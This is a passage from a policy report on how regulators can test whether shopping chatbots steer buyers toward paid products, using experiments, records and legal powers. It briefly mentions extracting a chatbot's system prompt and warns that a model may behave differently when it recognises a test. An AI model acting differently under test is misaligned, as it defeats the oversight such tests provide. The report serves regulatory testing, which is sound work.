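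A stricter version uses a promoted product that is worse in every respect, such as a machine that costs more, makes more noise and breaks down sooner. But most people will spot such a bad deal, and a sensible retailer would not promote one. A chatbot that cannot sell this machine may still steer shoppers toward one that is slightly better than its rivals and much too expensive, which is the more likely kind of steering.

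Another approach is to tell people about the promotion afterwards and ask whether they would make the same choice again. Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of the book they had picked, once before revealing which books were sponsored and once after. Before the disclosure, people who had talked to the persuasive chatbots kept their books about as often as anyone else. Afterwards, the share keeping them fell by about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points among people who had used search. Only 30% to 39% had kept their books before the disclosure, so the 5-point fall is a net loss of roughly one in seven of those who had kept them.

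Regret of this kind is hard to interpret. Some people may have realised they had picked the wrong book, while others may have disliked being manipulated. The fall was just as large among people the researchers had warned about the promotion from the start. A lack of regret doesn't prove that the choice was good either, since nobody had read the book yet and the chatbot's praise may still have been influencing people.

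### The transaction test

The transaction test compares people's choices with values they stated beforehand. Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues developed it in a study for the European Commission with 7,430 participants in Spain, Italy, Germany, Poland, Bulgaria and Sweden (*The transaction test*, 2026).

Participants first valued several features of an entertainment package, including a promise not to sell their data, at anything from nothing to €5 or more. They then chose between two packages that differed in substance only in data protection and price. The researchers set the discount for giving up data protection €2.50 below the participant's own valuation. Someone who had valued it at €4 would save only €1.50 by letting the company sell her data, so the cheaper package was the worse choice by her own valuation. Participants knew they would earn more for choosing in line with their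 earlier answers. They earned €5 if they did and 50 cents if they did not.

*Testing for Manipulation*, an earlier draft by the same researchers, explains why such inconsistency is a real loss. The woman in the example gives up data protection for €1.50. She values it at €4, so she would then pay that much to get it back, ending up with her original package and €2.50 less.

A control group saw a plain page, and other groups saw one of three dark patterns, all favouring the package that sold data. The first hid the data terms behind three dots. The second added an emotional message telling people not to waste time looking for something to watch. The third combined that message with a picture matched to the participant's gender and personality. The researchers also paid some participants to explain their choice, to represent the law's attentive average consumer, and charged others for every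 second they took, to represent vulnerable consumers.

| Page | Inferior choices by people who explained their choice | Inferior choices by people under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.8% | 45.5% |
| Hidden data terms | 12.3 points higher | 5.8 points higher |
| Emotional message | 6.0 points higher | 4.2 points higher (not significant) |
| Emotional message and matched picture | 9.8 points higher | 5.5 points higher |

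Even on the plain page, more than a third of people chose against their own stated values. The test therefore relies on how much this share differs between pages, not on the share itself. Time pressure led to more inferior choices but made the dark patterns less effective, perhaps because many of the people they would have swayed were already choosing badly. Adding a screen that asked people to confirm their choice, a remedy authorities might consider, made no significant difference.

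A second experiment, with 409 people in Italy, showed the test's main advantage over measuring only whether choices changed. This time Bogliacino and colleagues assigned each participant a value for data protection and paid them according to the value and price of what they chose. On the plain page, 36% made the inferior choice. A colourful page promoting the worse package raised this to 53%, and a page using the same tricks to promote the better one lowered it to 21%. An authority that looked only at whether the design changed behaviour would have objected to both pages. However, the helpful page did not significantly increase what people earned, so the evidence that it made them better off is weaker than the fall in mistakes suggests.

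The researchers worry that if authorities act against every effective design, firms will stop improving their websites. This is a fair concern, but the legal question in Britain and the EU is whether a practice is likely to change a decision, not whether the decision was inferior. An authority that always insisted on passing the transaction test would make its job harder than necessary. The test is more useful for answering a company that says its customers were happy with what they bought, and as evidence of injury in an American unfairness case.

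The result is biased if the design changes people's preferences, as Bogliacino and colleagues acknowledge. This is mostly not a problem with web pages, since three dots on a page do not alter how much anyone cares about privacy, but a sales conversation can change what people care about. Suppose a shopper says a quiet machine is worth an extra £60 to her, then raises that to £120 after talking to the chatbot and pays £100 more for one. She lost £40 by her first valuation but gained £20 by her second. The chatbot may have correctly pointed out that she will be sleeping next to the machine. It may also have exaggerated the noise of the cheaper one.

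Assigning values, as in the Italian experiment, does not solve this. A participant who earns money by following an assigned value has no reason to let the chatbot change her mind, so the experiment would miss the most important way a chatbot steers. An authority could instead ask the participant for her valuation before the conversation, after it, and again once she has read independent noise measurements. If the figure stays near £120, the chatbot probably taught her something. If it drops back toward £60, the conversation had inflated it. People who used the neutral counterpart should answer the same questions, because reading about noise might change anyone's valuation.

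### Good advice and paid partners

Comparing a chatbot with a neutral version largely answers the objection, which a company may raise, that any useful chatbot would fail these tests because all good advice persuades people. If both versions tell a shopper in a small flat to pay extra for a quiet machine, the resulting sales appear in both groups and cancel out. The remaining difference comes from persuasion that the retailer added for its own benefit or its partner's.

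Akbulut and colleagues instead distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people evidence and reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses or undermines their reasoning. This distinction helps in judging whether a practice is aggressive, but it is not a test for steering, because a chatbot can steer people using only accurate facts, for example by giving five about the promoted machine and one about its rival.

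The definition is harder to apply when a paid partner's product is also the best one. For example, Reimers and Waldfogel cite research which found that Amazon probably favours its own products and that shoppers like them. Suppose the £449 machine is the best choice for a particular shopper, and the neutral counterpart would recommend it just as strongly. The steering effect is then zero, although failing to disclose the payment could still be unlawful. But a reversal might show that the chatbot would recommend a worse machine if its manufacturer paid instead. In that case the recommendation depended on the payment and happened to be the best one, and the effect would no longer be zero if the retailer signed a contract with the other manufacturer instead.

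More often the promoted machine is best for some shoppers and not for others. In a hypothetical test, 100 shoppers use each version, and the machine is the best choice for 50 in each group. With the neutral counterpart, 40 of those 50 buy it, and so do 10 of the other 50. With the deployed chatbot, 45 of the first 50 buy it and 30 of the others do. The steering effect is 25 percentage points, but five of the 25 extra buyers got the machine that suited them best. They were steered too, since the payment changed their choice, but they weren't harmed. To separate them from the other 20, the authority has to record each shopper's needs before the conversation starts.

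de Cornière and Taylor (2019), in *A Model of Biased Intermediation*, define bias more narrowly, as the share of uninformed consumers whom an adviser wrongly directs to the seller it favours. That would leave out the five. Their economic model also allows for sellers' reactions. If sellers compete mainly on price, the favoured one can charge more because customers will come anyway, and bias always hurts consumers. If they compete mainly on quality, and better products earn higher margins, the favoured seller has more reason to improve its product, and consumers may even gain overall. A washing-machine manufacturer could respond in either way. An experiment with a fixed catalogue cannot detect such responses, so the authority would have to follow prices and product quality over time.

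## Obtaining access to the system

An authority can open a chatbot's public app and start testing the same day. It needs further access from the firm to switch off the chatbot's commercial instructions, read the ranking rules or find out what other customers bought. The table lists six kinds of access.

| Access | What the authority can establish | What it still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public app | What the chatbot tells users, and whether people choose differently with it than with ordinary search | Why it favours a product, or what the payments changed |
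| Developer interface | What the underlying model tends to do, and whether it follows a sales instruction | What the finished product does |
| System prompt and ranking rules | What the firm told the chatbot to do and how it selects products | Whether the rules change what people buy |
| Neutral counterpart supplied by the firm | What the commercial instructions and payments change, both in the answers and in participants' choices | How the firm's own customers behaved |
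| Conversation logs | What the chatbot told real customers, and what they bought if the logs link to sales | Usually, what they would have bought otherwise |
| The firm's own randomised tests | The effect on real customers of whatever the firm varied | The effect of anything the firm kept the same |

Screenshots from the public app can prove that a chatbot made a false claim, but not that it recommends the £449 washing machine because of a payment. Scripted users can show that the chatbot recommends the machine often, but the retailer will reply that it is a good machine. The contract, the system prompt and the ranking rules show whether payment influenced the recommendation. To find out how many shoppers bought the machine because of the payment, the authority needs a neutral version of the chatbot for comparison, or the results of a suitable randomised test that the retailer has already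 run.

### The developer interface is not the consumer product

Model developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive a reply. An API is convenient for testers because they can automate their tests and often choose a dated version of the model, which lets them repeat a test months later on the same version.

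But the API supplies only the model, without the retailer's system prompt, product search, memory or paid placements, any of which could cause the steering. The API also belongs to the model's developer, not the retailer, and other shops may use the same model with different instructions.

The API becomes much more useful once the authority has the system prompt and a record of what the product search passed to the model, because it can then replay real requests. Suppose it sends each of 500 requests for a washing machine to the model twice with the same list of products, once with the instruction to lead with premium machines and once without. If the model puts the £449 machine first in 60% of replies with the instruction and 35% without it, the instruction increases that share by 25 percentage points.

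A replay takes the list of products as given, so it cannot detect any bias in how the search selected them. It also works best for a single reply, because a shopper who had received a different reply would have typed something different next.

### What the firm's records add

Software can assemble a chatbot's system prompt separately for each conversation from a standard text, the shopper's location and that week's promotions. The authority should therefore ask for the templates, the code that fills them in and the history of changes. Testers can sometimes get a chatbot to output its instructions, but a model can also generate a plausible system prompt that is false. The authority should treat the output as a useful lead and check it against the firm's records.

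Ranking rules may be easier to interpret. Suppose the retailer scores each machine out of 10 for how well it matches the shopper's request, then adds a tenth of the profit in pounds. The £349 machine scores 8 for its match and earns £20, so its total is 10. The £449 machine scores 7 but earns £60, so its total is 13 and it comes first. Without the profit term, the order would reverse. If the retailer uses a trained model instead of a formula, the authority can ask the retailer to rerun past searches with every machine's profit set to the same figure. This will understate the bias if the retailer trained the model to maximise profit, because the model may have learned to favour expensive brands directly.

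Conversation logs show what happened to real customers, but they have no control group. Sometimes a change in the firm's conduct provides a comparison. *Implications of behavioural economics for the pro-competitive regulation of digital platforms* (Fletcher and Vasas, 2024) describes how the European Commission used click records in its Google Shopping case. Google supplied data covering 2008 to 2016. Traffic to its own shopping service rose steeply soon after it changed its rankings, while traffic to competing services fell.

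An authority could use the start of a manufacturer's payments in the same way. Suppose the £449 machine's share of washing-machine sales through the chatbot rises from 30% to 45% once the payments begin. Over the same weeks, its share of sales through the shop's ordinary search box, which the payments do not affect, rises from 25% to 31%, perhaps because of a television campaign. The estimated effect of the payments is the 15-point rise through the chatbot minus the 6-point rise through the search box, or 9 percentage points. This assumes that both shares would have risen by the same amount without the payments, which the retailer can dispute.

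Along with the text of each conversation, the authority needs a record of the time, the versions of the model and system prompt, the products that the search returned, any advertisement on the screen and what the customer bought. Without the list of products, the authority could not tell from the transcript that the £349 machine was missing from the search results.

The firm's own randomised tests are often the best evidence of effect, because they involve real customers spending their own money. Firms that sell advertising often keep a holdout group, a small random share of users who see no ads, to measure what the ads earn. If a chatbot's operator has such a group, much of the authority's experiment may already exist. But the firm chose what to vary, so its tests may not measure the effect the authority is interested in. For example, a test of two sales pitches shows which one sells more,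 but not what customers would have bought without either.

An authority should ask for every test that involved rankings, sponsored products or sales instructions, including any that the firm abandoned. It should also ask how many users the firm assigned to each group. If the firm says it split users evenly but the data contain 50,000 in one group and 48,500 in the other, some users are missing from one group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 100,000 tests. The authority needs to know why the users are missing before it relies on the result.

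### Practical obstacles

Terms of use often forbid opening accounts or collecting answers automatically. A firm that notices such accounts can close them halfway through a test, and its chatbot may behave differently if it detects one. Asking for permission solves the contractual problem but alerts the firm that a test is coming. Human testers who type the messages are slower but less conspicuous.

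The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 lets consumer enforcers make test purchases, and the EU's Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation requires national authorities to have a similar power, under a cover identity where necessary. Both powers apply more clearly to a tester who buys a washing machine than to a program that holds 5,000 conversations and buys nothing. Before the test, an authority should settle with its lawyers whether these powers cover it, and should not assume that a university working for the authority has the same protection.

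Personalisation makes a new account unrepresentative. ChatGPT's ads depend partly on the user's past chats, so an account opened yesterday may get different ads from one used for a year. The tester can build an invented history over several weeks, but it will be realistic only if she knows what real histories look like. Alternatively, volunteers can let the authority run tests through their own accounts, but the test messages may enter the chatbot's memory and affect the advice the volunteers get later. Each volunteer should be able to delete those messages.

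The operator may also change the chatbot during the test without telling anyone. The authority can detect large changes by recording the time of every conversation and repeating a fixed set of messages each day. The earlier version can be restored only if the operator has kept the model version, the system prompt, the ranking rules and a copy of the catalogue with the prices at the time. A retailer that rents its model may be unable to keep it, so the authority may also have to approach the model's developer, and do so early.

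Firms often regard their prompts and ranking rules as trade secrets. Confidentiality does not usually stop an authority with compulsory powers from obtaining them, but it limits what the authority can publish and complicates disclosure to other parties. Legal privilege gives firms stronger protection. Under the UK's digital markets powers, for example, the CMA cannot demand a lawyer's confidential advice to the firm.

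Users' privacy is a better reason for caution than commercial secrecy. A log of shopping conversations will contain remarks about babies, debts and illnesses, from people who never agreed to take part in an investigation. The authority can reduce the intrusion by taking a random sample and having the firm remove names and addresses. It can also write the analysis and have the firm run it, so that only totals leave the firm.

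That last arrangement requires a way to check that the firm ran the analysis on complete data. One way is to look for the authority's own conversations in the logs. If its testers have discussed washing machines with the chatbot 200 times, all 200 conversations should be there. If the firm had lost or removed 2% of conversations about washing machines at random, the chance that all 200 survived would be under 2%. The check is less reliable if the firm can identify the testers' accounts.

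Volunteers can also supply logs without the firm's help. Data protection law in the UK and the EU gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, and some chatbots have an export button. For example, a few hundred people who recently bought a washing machine could share their conversations about the purchase. These would show what the chatbot said to real shoppers, but probably not which products its search returned, and the volunteers would not be a random sample of customers.

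Finally, the firm or its engineers may be abroad. Authorities can often demand information that a company stores in another country, but they have much less power to enter a foreign office or question someone who works there.

### Compulsory powers in the United Kingdom

The CMA's powers depend on which of its functions it is exercising. The table sets out the most relevant ones.

| Power | When the CMA can use it | What it could obtain |
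|---|---|---|
| Information notice under consumer law | In a consumer case | Contracts, prompts, logs and past tests |
| Information notice under section 69 of the DMCC Act | When the information is relevant to its digital markets functions | The same, plus a new test or a change in the firm's conduct |
| Access under section 71 | When a designated firm, or one under investigation for a suspected breach of the digital markets rules, has not complied with a notice or has not helped a skilled person | A chance to watch the firm run the test |
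| Skilled person's report under section 79 | For a designated firm, or one under investigation for designation or a suspected breach | An independent expert's examination of the system |
| Implementation trial | After a market investigation has found a problem | A comparison of ways to carry out an information remedy |

In a consumer case, the CMA relies on Schedule 5 to the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which lets it require a person, by notice, to provide specified information and to create documents, such as a list of every payment for promotion. An amendment made by Schedule 17 to the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets a court impose a financial penalty for ignoring a notice. The CMA can also use its direct enforcement powers, without going to court, against firms that ignore a statutory notice or give it false or misleading information, according to its *Competition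 and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026), a paper for the OECD.

These consumer powers cover most of the records an authority would want, but they include no express power to make the retailer build a neutral counterpart and test it on customers. The retailer might agree to do so, perhaps as part of a settlement, and the CMA could then act directly if the retailer broke a formal undertaking. By that stage, though, the CMA would be checking a remedy rather than deciding whether to bring a case.

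The CMA's digital markets powers go further. Section 69 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* allows the CMA to require a firm to generate information, and to collect or keep information that the firm otherwise would not. For this purpose, the CMA can order the firm to perform a specified demonstration or test, or to vary its usual conduct towards "some or all users". The section came into force on 1 January 2025, according to the current text of the Act (*Part 1 Digital Markets*).

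On this wording, the CMA could order a field experiment. For example, it could require a firm to give a random 5% of its UK users a chatbot without paid placements for four weeks, then report what each group bought. Outsiders cannot run this comparison, which would measure how much the paid placements steer real customers.

Section 69 applies to any "person", although Amazon's account of the regime, mentioned earlier, describes it as a power over designated firms. The information must be relevant to one of the CMA's digital markets functions, such as deciding whether to designate a firm or what rules to impose on it. The CMA could therefore use the power before designation, and could demand information from a company that it never intends to designate. It could not safely order a test under section 69 just to support an ordinary consumer case against a washing-machine retailer, since the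 retailer would argue that the CMA had used the power for the wrong purpose.

Designation may not cover all of a company's products. When the CMA designated Google in general search in October 2025, it included AI Overviews and AI Mode, which generate answers within Google's search service. It left out the Gemini assistant and said it would keep that decision under review. A test of shopping advice in AI Mode would therefore fit the regime more easily than the same test in Gemini.

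Section 71 lets the CMA supervise the collection of information, observe a firm's conduct towards users or watch a test, but only after the firm has failed to comply with an information notice or to help a skilled person. These powers are useful if the CMA suspects that the firm has set up the "neutral" version badly.

Section 79 may suit a chatbot better. The CMA can appoint a skilled person to report on the system, or require the firm to appoint one the CMA has approved. The firm must give that expert reasonable access to its premises, equipment, services, information and staff, and the CMA can make the firm pay the expert. Few authorities employ many people who can analyse a large company's ad auction, so an outside expert could supply skills they lack.

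The Act also prohibits anyone who knows or suspects that a breach investigation is likely from destroying or concealing relevant information without a reasonable excuse. This would plainly cover emails about the system prompt. It may also cover an old prompt or ranking model that the firm would normally overwrite, but section 69 lets the CMA require a firm to retain information, so the CMA would be wise to name such items in a notice.

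Several of these powers do not extend beyond the UK. The CMA can demand information wherever a firm stores it, and sections 71 and 79 cover services that a firm provides from abroad. They do not cover premises, equipment or individuals outside the UK, and the CMA cannot compel an engineer in California to attend an interview. McQuail, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* that, in competition cases, the CMA can send information requests to people abroad if they are under investigation or have a "UK connection". Overseas companies had challenged the CMA's earlier attempts to send such requests abroad.

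The power to order trials of information remedies, described earlier, is much narrower than section 69. Under the *Enterprise Act 2002*, the CMA can begin a trial only when it is already minded to take remedial action after a market investigation, which is too late to help it decide whether a chatbot steers people.

The CMA has investigated an AI product under its consumer powers, but not over what a chatbot recommends. In *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026), Cochrane, the CMA's head of consumer protection, reports 20 investigations since the new regime began. The closest to a case about chatbot recommendations opened in July 2026 and concerns how Microsoft told customers about changes to their Microsoft 365 subscriptions, including the addition of its AI assistant, Copilot. For that case, the CMA needs the messages Microsoft sent and perhaps evidence of how customers understood them, but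 it does not need to test Copilot's answers.

### Compulsory powers in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act gives the European Commission strong powers over very large online platforms and search engines, which are services the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, the Commission or the national regulator can demand data and an explanation of how an algorithm works and how the firm tested it. The Commission can also carry out inspections under Article 69, and under Article 72 it can order access to databases and algorithms and appoint outside experts.

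Researchers can also apply for data. National regulators can approve, or "vet", researchers who want to study systemic risks, which include harm to consumer protection, so a university could use this route to study steering. It could use only the data that the regulator approved, and the Act does not entitle researchers to a modified version of the service.

Under Article 39, a designated service that carries advertising must also keep a public archive of its ads. The archive must show who paid for each ad, when it ran, its main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. If a designated chatbot carried ads, an authority could use the archive to compare the advertisers with the products the chatbot recommends, and would not need to ask the company for anything.

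All this applies only to designated services. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. However, the extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company of a designation, not when a service exceeds the threshold. The Commission publishes a list of designated services, and an authority should check it for both the service and the feature it wants to test. A retailer's own chatbot is very unlikely to qualify.

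A chatbot can also fall under these powers because it is part of a designated search engine. In 2024 the Commission used a binding request to obtain information from Microsoft about the risks of generative AI in Bing, including its Copilot chatbot. The request concerned matters such as false information and elections, not shopping, but the Commission could use the same power to obtain documents about sponsored recommendations if it needed them to enforce the Act.

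The Digital Markets Act covers gatekeepers, the large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 21 lets the Commission demand access to a gatekeeper's data and algorithms, and information about its testing. The Act's list of services includes virtual assistants, which it defines as software that processes tasks or questions and provides access to other services or controls devices. A chatbot that finds and orders a washing machine seems to fit that definition, but the Commission would still have to designate it.

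Fletcher and Vasas argue that gatekeepers will need to test their designs to show that they comply. The Act requires a gatekeeper's measures to be effective, and Article 13 forbids it to undermine them through interface design. If a gatekeeper has to let users choose a rival assistant, for example, it should be able to show that people can find and understand the choice. The firm would then bear some of the cost of testing, and the Commission could ask for the results. But the duties concern fair access for competitors more than good advice for shoppers, so a gatekeeper could pass every test and still run a chatbot that recommends overpriced products.

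Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, the kind that most chatbots use. It can do so when documents are not enough to establish whether the developer has complied with the Act, or when it is investigating systemic risks. The Office can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. That would reveal a good deal about the model's capability, but little about a retailer's chatbot that adds its own prompt and ranking system.

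When the same company develops both the model and the finished system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office can also supervise the system itself, including its compliance with the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation. National authorities supervise the retailer's chatbot. Neither the AI Office nor the national authorities could use the Act to investigate ordinary steering that causes no significant harm.

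National consumer authorities have to rely on their ordinary powers for most shopping chatbots in the EU. For cross-border cases, the Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation requires that authorities at least be able to demand documents and data, inspect premises and make test purchases. As in the UK, these powers are enough to obtain the prompt and the contract, but they do not clearly entitle an authority to a neutral version of the chatbot for comparison.

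### Compulsory powers in the United States

One of the FTC's two main ways to obtain information about a chatbot is the civil investigative demand, which it can issue when investigating unfair or deceptive practices. The demand works like a subpoena and can require a company to provide documents, written answers and testimony. The company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

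The FTC can order companies to file special reports about their business under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of breaking the law. It can use these orders to learn how the whole industry handles paid recommendations before it chooses a case. Sending the same questions to several firms makes their answers easier to compare.

The FTC has used both powers on companies that make chatbots. In 2023 *The Washington Post* reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand about data security and false statements about real people. In September 2025 the FTC sent section 6(b) orders about companion chatbots to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. It was mainly concerned with children's safety, but it also asked how the companies make money from users' engagement and how they test for harm. An order about shopping could ask similar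 questions. On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed an inquiry into AI companies, but this confirmation alone does not show that it has tested a chatbot or measured any effect on consumers.

Section 69 allows the CMA to make a company change its chatbot for a random group of users, but neither power expressly allows the FTC to do this. The FTC can demand the results of past tests and ask detailed questions about them. If the company never ran the comparison the FTC needs, the FTC has to persuade it to do so or run its own experiment from outside the company.

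### When firms cooperate before launch

UK regulators have recently obtained changes to AI products without announcing any compulsory order. The CMA, the FCA, the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator, the ICO, work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October 2026 they published the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, a joint statement on how existing rules apply to personal AI agents and how the regulators will collaborate.

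On 16 November they sent ministers a joint letter, which the DRCF (2026) published, on what they expect from firms that bring such agents to market. They wrote that some firms had approached regulators early and constructively, but that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Loosemore (2026) quotes this passage in *Latest Agentic Score*, a blog post on digital government, and reads the letter as a warning to firms to talk to regulators before launching.

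Meta's launch of Muse eight days later shows that early contact can lead a company to make voluntary commitments. Meta changed its terms after talks with the CMA and agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the ICO. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the scheme will let the regulator scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as the product develops.

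That is more than an outsider could learn from the app, and the reporting will continue after launch, when Muse may change. But the ICO is concerned with how Muse uses personal data. Reports on that subject might show which past conversations influence a recommendation, but not whether a retailer paid for it. The CMA could ask Meta for a parallel scheme that covers payments, rankings and the results of A/B tests.

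The DRCF regulators have also set up an online form where people can describe their experience of Muse and other agents. People who notice a problem are not a representative sample, and those an agent has successfully steered may not notice anything. Testers can still use the complaints to decide which products and phrases to try first.

Earlier in the autumn, ten large AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made or promised wider changes after the ICO examined how they handle personal data, as Heaton (2026) reports in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* The ICO plans to check that they keep their promises.

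Cooperation of this kind is quick and can prevent harm. Its weakness for measuring steering is that the firm decides how much to show, and a company with an embarrassing A/B test is unlikely to volunteer it. An authority that starts with a friendly request should still put it in writing and specify the records it wants, so that it can later issue a formal notice for whatever the firm left out.

### Would safety evaluators' access be enough?

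AI companies have recently given some outside safety evaluators, who study whether AI systems might behave dangerously, far more access than consumer authorities usually get. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes Anthropic's arrangements, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | What a consumer authority needs |
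|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Its own staff, or experts it has chosen |
| How much | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | Prompts, rankings, ad systems, logs and a neutral counterpart |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | The full evidence for its own file, even if it publishes less |

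Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more generous. An evaluator with an employee's access can come across documents that she might not have known to request under an agreed scope. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

Neither arrangement would serve a consumer authority as it stands. The evaluators are looking for dangerous behaviour, and their findings might not cover advertising. Redactions that are harmless in a safety report could remove figures that a consumer case depends on, such as a manufacturer's payment or the weight a ranking gives to profit. A delay could also matter if the authority has a statutory deadline. Access at a model developer would not reveal what a retailer has done with the model.

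The arrangements weaken one common objection, that outsiders cannot work inside an AI company without endangering its secrets. If six METR staff can have access similar to an employee's, a company will find it harder to argue that two experts from a consumer authority cannot inspect its ad system. Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners, officials who work inside large banks. Unlike those examiners, who have legal authority, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

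In the UK, a skilled person appointed under section 79 would have a role closer to a bank examiner's. The CMA could appoint an organisation with METR's technical skills, which would report to the CMA, so the firm could not redact the report before the CMA read it. But that power does not cover ordinary retailers.

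## Testing the chatbot with scripted users

A test with scripted users needs no participants, so it is cheaper than a trial with people and usually comes first. The tester sends the chatbot pairs of conversations that differ in only one detail, such as the shopper's budget, and compares the answers. Researchers have long tested employers in the same way, by sending out CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name.

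Public bodies already put scripted questions to chatbots. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice (Euronews, 2025). The same two parties came top in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% with one chatbot, according to the authority's press release (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). The authority could recognise a wrong answer because it knew which party each profile was meant to fit. Shopping questions, such as which washing machine to buy, seldom have one right answer, so a shopping test needs matched pairs.

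### Changing one thing at a time

| What the tester changes | Example | What a consistent difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| The brand that pays | Switch the payment from one manufacturer to another | Payment influences the answer |
| The shopper's budget | "About £400" becomes "about £600" | The chatbot adjusts its advice to what people can spend |
| The order of products | The same five machines in a different order | Position in the list influences the answer |
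| The brand name | Swap the names on two product pages | The name matters apart from the product |
| The shopper's circumstances | She mentions that she has lost her job | The chatbot treats vulnerable people differently |

Changing who pays requires access to the firm's system. From the public app, a tester can change only what the shopper types.

In their flight test, Wu and colleagues varied how wealthy the user seemed. On average, models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to apparently wealthy users 64.1% of the time and to apparently poor ones 48.6% of the time. The sponsored flight was no better than the cheap one, so the wealthier users got worse advice. Recommending more expensive products to wealthier users may be reasonable when those products are better.

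Testers who change one detail about a scripted buyer can easily change another by accident. Turning her from a student into a surgeon raises her income, but may also suggest that she is short of time. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) described each buyer in three sentences, covering stage of life, experience with the product and attitude to price. In one variant they changed only the sentence about price. When they asked models to rank five product pages, they presented the pages in ten different orders, so that each page appeared in every position equally often.

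### Running the conversations

The prompts should come from real shopping questions. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* took its 117 questions from 2,528 requests for buying advice that the researchers found in two public collections of chatbot conversations. The questions had a median length of eight words, and the researchers kept the original spelling mistakes. People interested in technology are overrepresented in those collections, so a retailer's own logs would be a better source. Wording can greatly affect the results. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) cites research in which replacing words with synonyms changed the rate at which models mentioned a brand by up to 78 percentage points.

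Every conversation should start from the same state. The test with 117 questions used a new browser profile each time, no login, and Dutch internet addresses. In September 2025, the consumer group Which? put 40 consumer questions to six AI tools, resetting a virtual computer to a saved state between questions. Two of the tools answered a question about tax refunds with links to both the free government service and companies that charge high fees. Which? asked each tool each question only once, so its test cannot show how often such links appear.

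A scripted shopper must also answer the chatbot's questions. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, 82% of ChatGPT's answers that recommended a product included a question for the user, as did 94% of Gemini's. The tester can prepare a sheet of facts about the shopper (two loads a week, a small flat, no strong feelings about noise) and use it in every conversation. If the chatbot asks about something not on the sheet, the shopper says she doesn't mind. The chatbot's questions may also be evidence of steering.

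Conversations in a pair should run close together in time, so that a price change or a model update affects both. The tester should record the date and time, the location, the full text, a screenshot and any version number. ChatGPT does not show logged-out users which model produced the answer, so the date may be the only record of the version.

Some failures produce no error message. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four models questions such as who is the best estate agent in Warsaw. The first 600 requests to OpenAI went through an interface that did not support web search for those models, so the answers came from training alone, and Żatuchin had to collect them all again. *Just Ask for a Table*, which repeated the flight test, reports three similar silent failures. Reading a few dozen pilot answers in full is a quick precaution.

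A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so the messages should look like those of ordinary shoppers.

### Why 1,000 conversations can be worth 149

A chatbot's answers to the same question can vary a lot, so one answer is weak evidence of what it usually recommends. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* compared pairs of ChatGPT's answers to the same question and found that, on average, only 18% of the products named in either answer appeared in both. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

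Repeating the same prompt helps less than it seems to. Suppose an authority runs 50 prompts 20 times each. If a question about quiet machines has produced the £449 machine in all of the first 19 runs, the twentieth will add almost nothing. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to AI:

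design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs of each prompt, and ρ is the within-prompt correlation, the share of total variation in results that comes from differences between prompts. It ranges from 0, when two runs of the same prompt are no more alike than runs of different prompts, to 1, when every run of a prompt gives the same result. With 20 runs of each prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 1,000 conversations carry as much information as about 149 independent ones.

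The table shows other ways to allocate 1,000 conversations, again with a correlation of 0.3. The margin of error is for a result near 50%.

| Prompts | Runs of each | Design effect | Equivalent independent conversations | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 6.7 | 149 | 8.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.7 | 270 | 6.0 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.2 | 455 | 4.6 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.3 | 769 | 3.5 points |

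Adding more prompts is nearly always better than running the same prompts more times. Even with unlimited runs, 50 prompts can give only as much information as about 167 independent conversations, because each prompt is equivalent to at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, of them.

The correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same prompt is realistic. *Who Gets Named* measured a correlation of 0.258 in 2,400 answers to 120 prompts, which made them about as informative as 407 independent answers. Each prompt's 20 answers came from four different models, so the correlation for a single chatbot would probably be higher.

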